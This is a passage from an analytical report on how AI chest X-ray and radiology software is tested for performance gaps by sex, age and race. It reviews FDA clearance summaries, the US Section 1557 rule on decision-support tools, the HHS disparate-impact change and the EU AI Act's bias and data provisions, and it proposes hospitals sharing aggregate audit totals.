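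Many of the test sets are also too small for reanalysis to fill this gap. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test software that detects tuberculosis, mostly on chest X-rays. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points in each sex requires about 139 women and 139 men with tuberculosis, and 14 of the datasets probably have fewer. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 90% in one sex and 85% in the other requires about 680 of each. If the disease is equally common in women and men, only two of the 21 datasets have that many.

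*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a systematic review of American research, found that several AI systems for radiology and related fields performed differently across racial groups. It also cites evidence that non-white patients were less likely than white patients to complete the recommended follow-up for a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. This difference could bias a test that relies on later scans.

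### FDA guidance and clearance summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials and found that researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness.

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence. If nobody published the older device's results by patient group, equivalence to it is no evidence of how the new one performs in those groups.

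Surveys of these summaries have found little demographic detail. An early one covered 118 imaging algorithms, of which 17 had no validation data and only nine had validation sets of more than 1,000 patients. According to Health Imaging's *Lack of transparency in FDA-regulated AI and ML imaging software*, most of the algorithms came without patient demographics. A later survey of 692 radiology devices, which RAPS (2025) covered, found results by sex in 28.7% of the clinical studies and by age in 23.2%. Only a few percent of summaries give patients' race, and without it nobody can calculate results for Black women.

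OPEN MINDS reports that the FDA's 2021 guiding principles called for data that represent the patient population, and that its 2025 guidance suggested that companies report demographic data or justify leaving them out. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so neither document requires companies to report results by sex, age or race, or by combinations of them.

Developers disclose less than these recommendations call for. Of 24 authorized AI devices for dementia, 12 had no public information about their training or validation data. HMP Global Learning Network reports that demographic information was incomplete for 23 of the 24, with no justification. The FDA presumably authorized most of these devices before the 2025 guidance, so the figures do not show how companies have responded to it.

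The same problem exists in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 approved products and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of them had results by scanner manufacturer. One lung-nodule detector, for instance, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines. Companies can evidently break down their results by factors they consider important, and a patient's sex is as easy to record as the make of a scanner.

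### The American rule on decision-support tools

A separate American rule applies to hospitals instead of developers. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs, and DLA Piper (2024) notes that it covers any provider that receives Medicare payments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, or 45 CFR 92.210, sets out three duties:

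- A hospital must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors" measuring any of these attributes.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second duty fits a risk calculator that takes the patient's race as an input better than it fits a chest X-ray model. An image-only model has no input labeled "race", although networks can predict race from the pixels. If an X-ray does not count as a factor that measures race, a hospital has no specific duty to look for such a model or reduce its risks, and only the general prohibition applies. DLA Piper similarly criticizes the rule for not directly addressing implicit bias, which accounts for much of the bias in medical AI.

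The rule does not require results for any patient group, whether defined by one trait or several. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told hospitals in a letter that the rule does not prescribe how to identify the risk. HHS describes the duty as ongoing, so a single check when the hospital buys the software would not be enough.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided other provisions of the same regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the Federal Register (2026) notice, these provisions are void only to that extent, so the duties concerning race, sex and age remain in place.

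A change to the HHS regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act may matter more. Title VI prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs, and Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from it. In July 2026, HHS ended liability under these regulations for disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one racial group more than others even if nobody intends it. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The office will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

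When a model misses disease more often in Black patients, the gap is normally a disparate impact, because no one intended it. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal the rule on decision-support tools. But it leaves unclear whether HHS would treat an unintended racial gap as discrimination under that rule, and it gives hospitals less reason to look for one. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, responding to a similar Justice Department change, argues that the rescinded protections let communities challenge policies that look neutral but cause harm.

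HHS also removed a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they underserved. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients might have cited that provision in its defense.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires developers to look for and correct biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. These duties, which would most directly affect chest X-ray software, do not yet apply. The Act's original schedule had all rules in effect by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028.

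One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards describing how developers can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Two exceptions could reduce the effect of the rules even after 2028. If a product of the same type and model was already on the market, the developer can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The European Commission can also limit some duties where medical device law already provides equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify which duties.

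The Act requires developers to look for bias but does not list the groups they must compare. Instructions for use must include performance figures for specific groups of people "when appropriate", so developers may report results for Black women but are not required to. The missing standards could resolve this by naming combined groups or setting minimum group sizes.

The 2026 amendments also made it easier to use sensitive data in audits. European law gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, though not to a patient's sex or age. Developers of high-risk systems may now process specially protected data to detect and correct bias if they meet several conditions:

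- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- They limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- They do not let other parties have access to it.
- They delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.

The amendments extend this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, but state that it does not oblige them to check for bias. The permission takes effect before the duties, which start in 2028, so developers can use it to prepare.

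Some of these safeguards make an intersectional audit harder. Few hospitals see enough Black women with a given disease to measure a moderate gap, yet the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent hospitals from pooling patient records or giving them to an outside auditor. A hospital that deletes the data after one audit may have to collect it again for the next, unless it has another lawful reason to keep it.

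### The dispute over collecting race data

Auditors can't use race data that nobody has recorded, even if they have permission. Three of the five datasets in the CheXzero study lack it. Carey reports in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that a study led by the radiologist Paul Yi found race or ethnicity recorded for only 17% of participants in 23 public chest X-ray datasets. That figure may instead be the share of datasets that record race or ethnicity, since four of 23 also rounds to 17%.

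The main argument for collecting race data is that a model can detect race in the image even when the records omit it. Leaving race out of the records therefore hides unequal treatment from auditors but does not prevent it. The European Union accepts part of this argument and describes bias detection as a "substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination.

Collecting race data for audits can conflict with patients' right to keep that information private. If someone steals the data or uses it for another purpose, it can also enable the discrimination that an audit is meant to find. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities accepted the use of such data against bias, but wanted it to be strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

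Walston and colleagues go further, calling demands for more rigorous data collection "as impractical as it is unhelpful", because patients may decline to answer. They suggest that researchers who lack demographic data also test the product on a benchmark dataset that includes such data. Testing on a benchmark protects local patients' privacy and could reveal a serious fault in the product, but the result may not apply to the hospital's own patients. Most public benchmarks with race data are also American, and a developer may already have trained its product on them.

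An auditor could try to avoid the problem by using a network to predict each patient's race from the X-ray. With an AUC of 0.98, such a network could identify about 90% of Black patients while mislabeling 5% of the others. If 5.4% of patients are Black, as in CheXpert, only about half of those it labeled Black would be Black. A true gap of 10 percentage points in the rate of missed disease would then appear as about 5. Predicting race would also override the choice of patients who had declined to disclose it.

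A better compromise is for each hospital to ask patients to volunteer their demographic details, keep the answers in its own systems, and share only totals, such as how many Black women had an effusion and how many of those effusions the model missed. Researchers can combine totals from many hospitals without seeing any patient's record. Hospitals might have to withhold very small totals because they could identify someone, and patients who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. The totals would still provide evidence that product summaries and most published tests now lack. Hospitals would have to agree on the racial categories and thresholds before counting.
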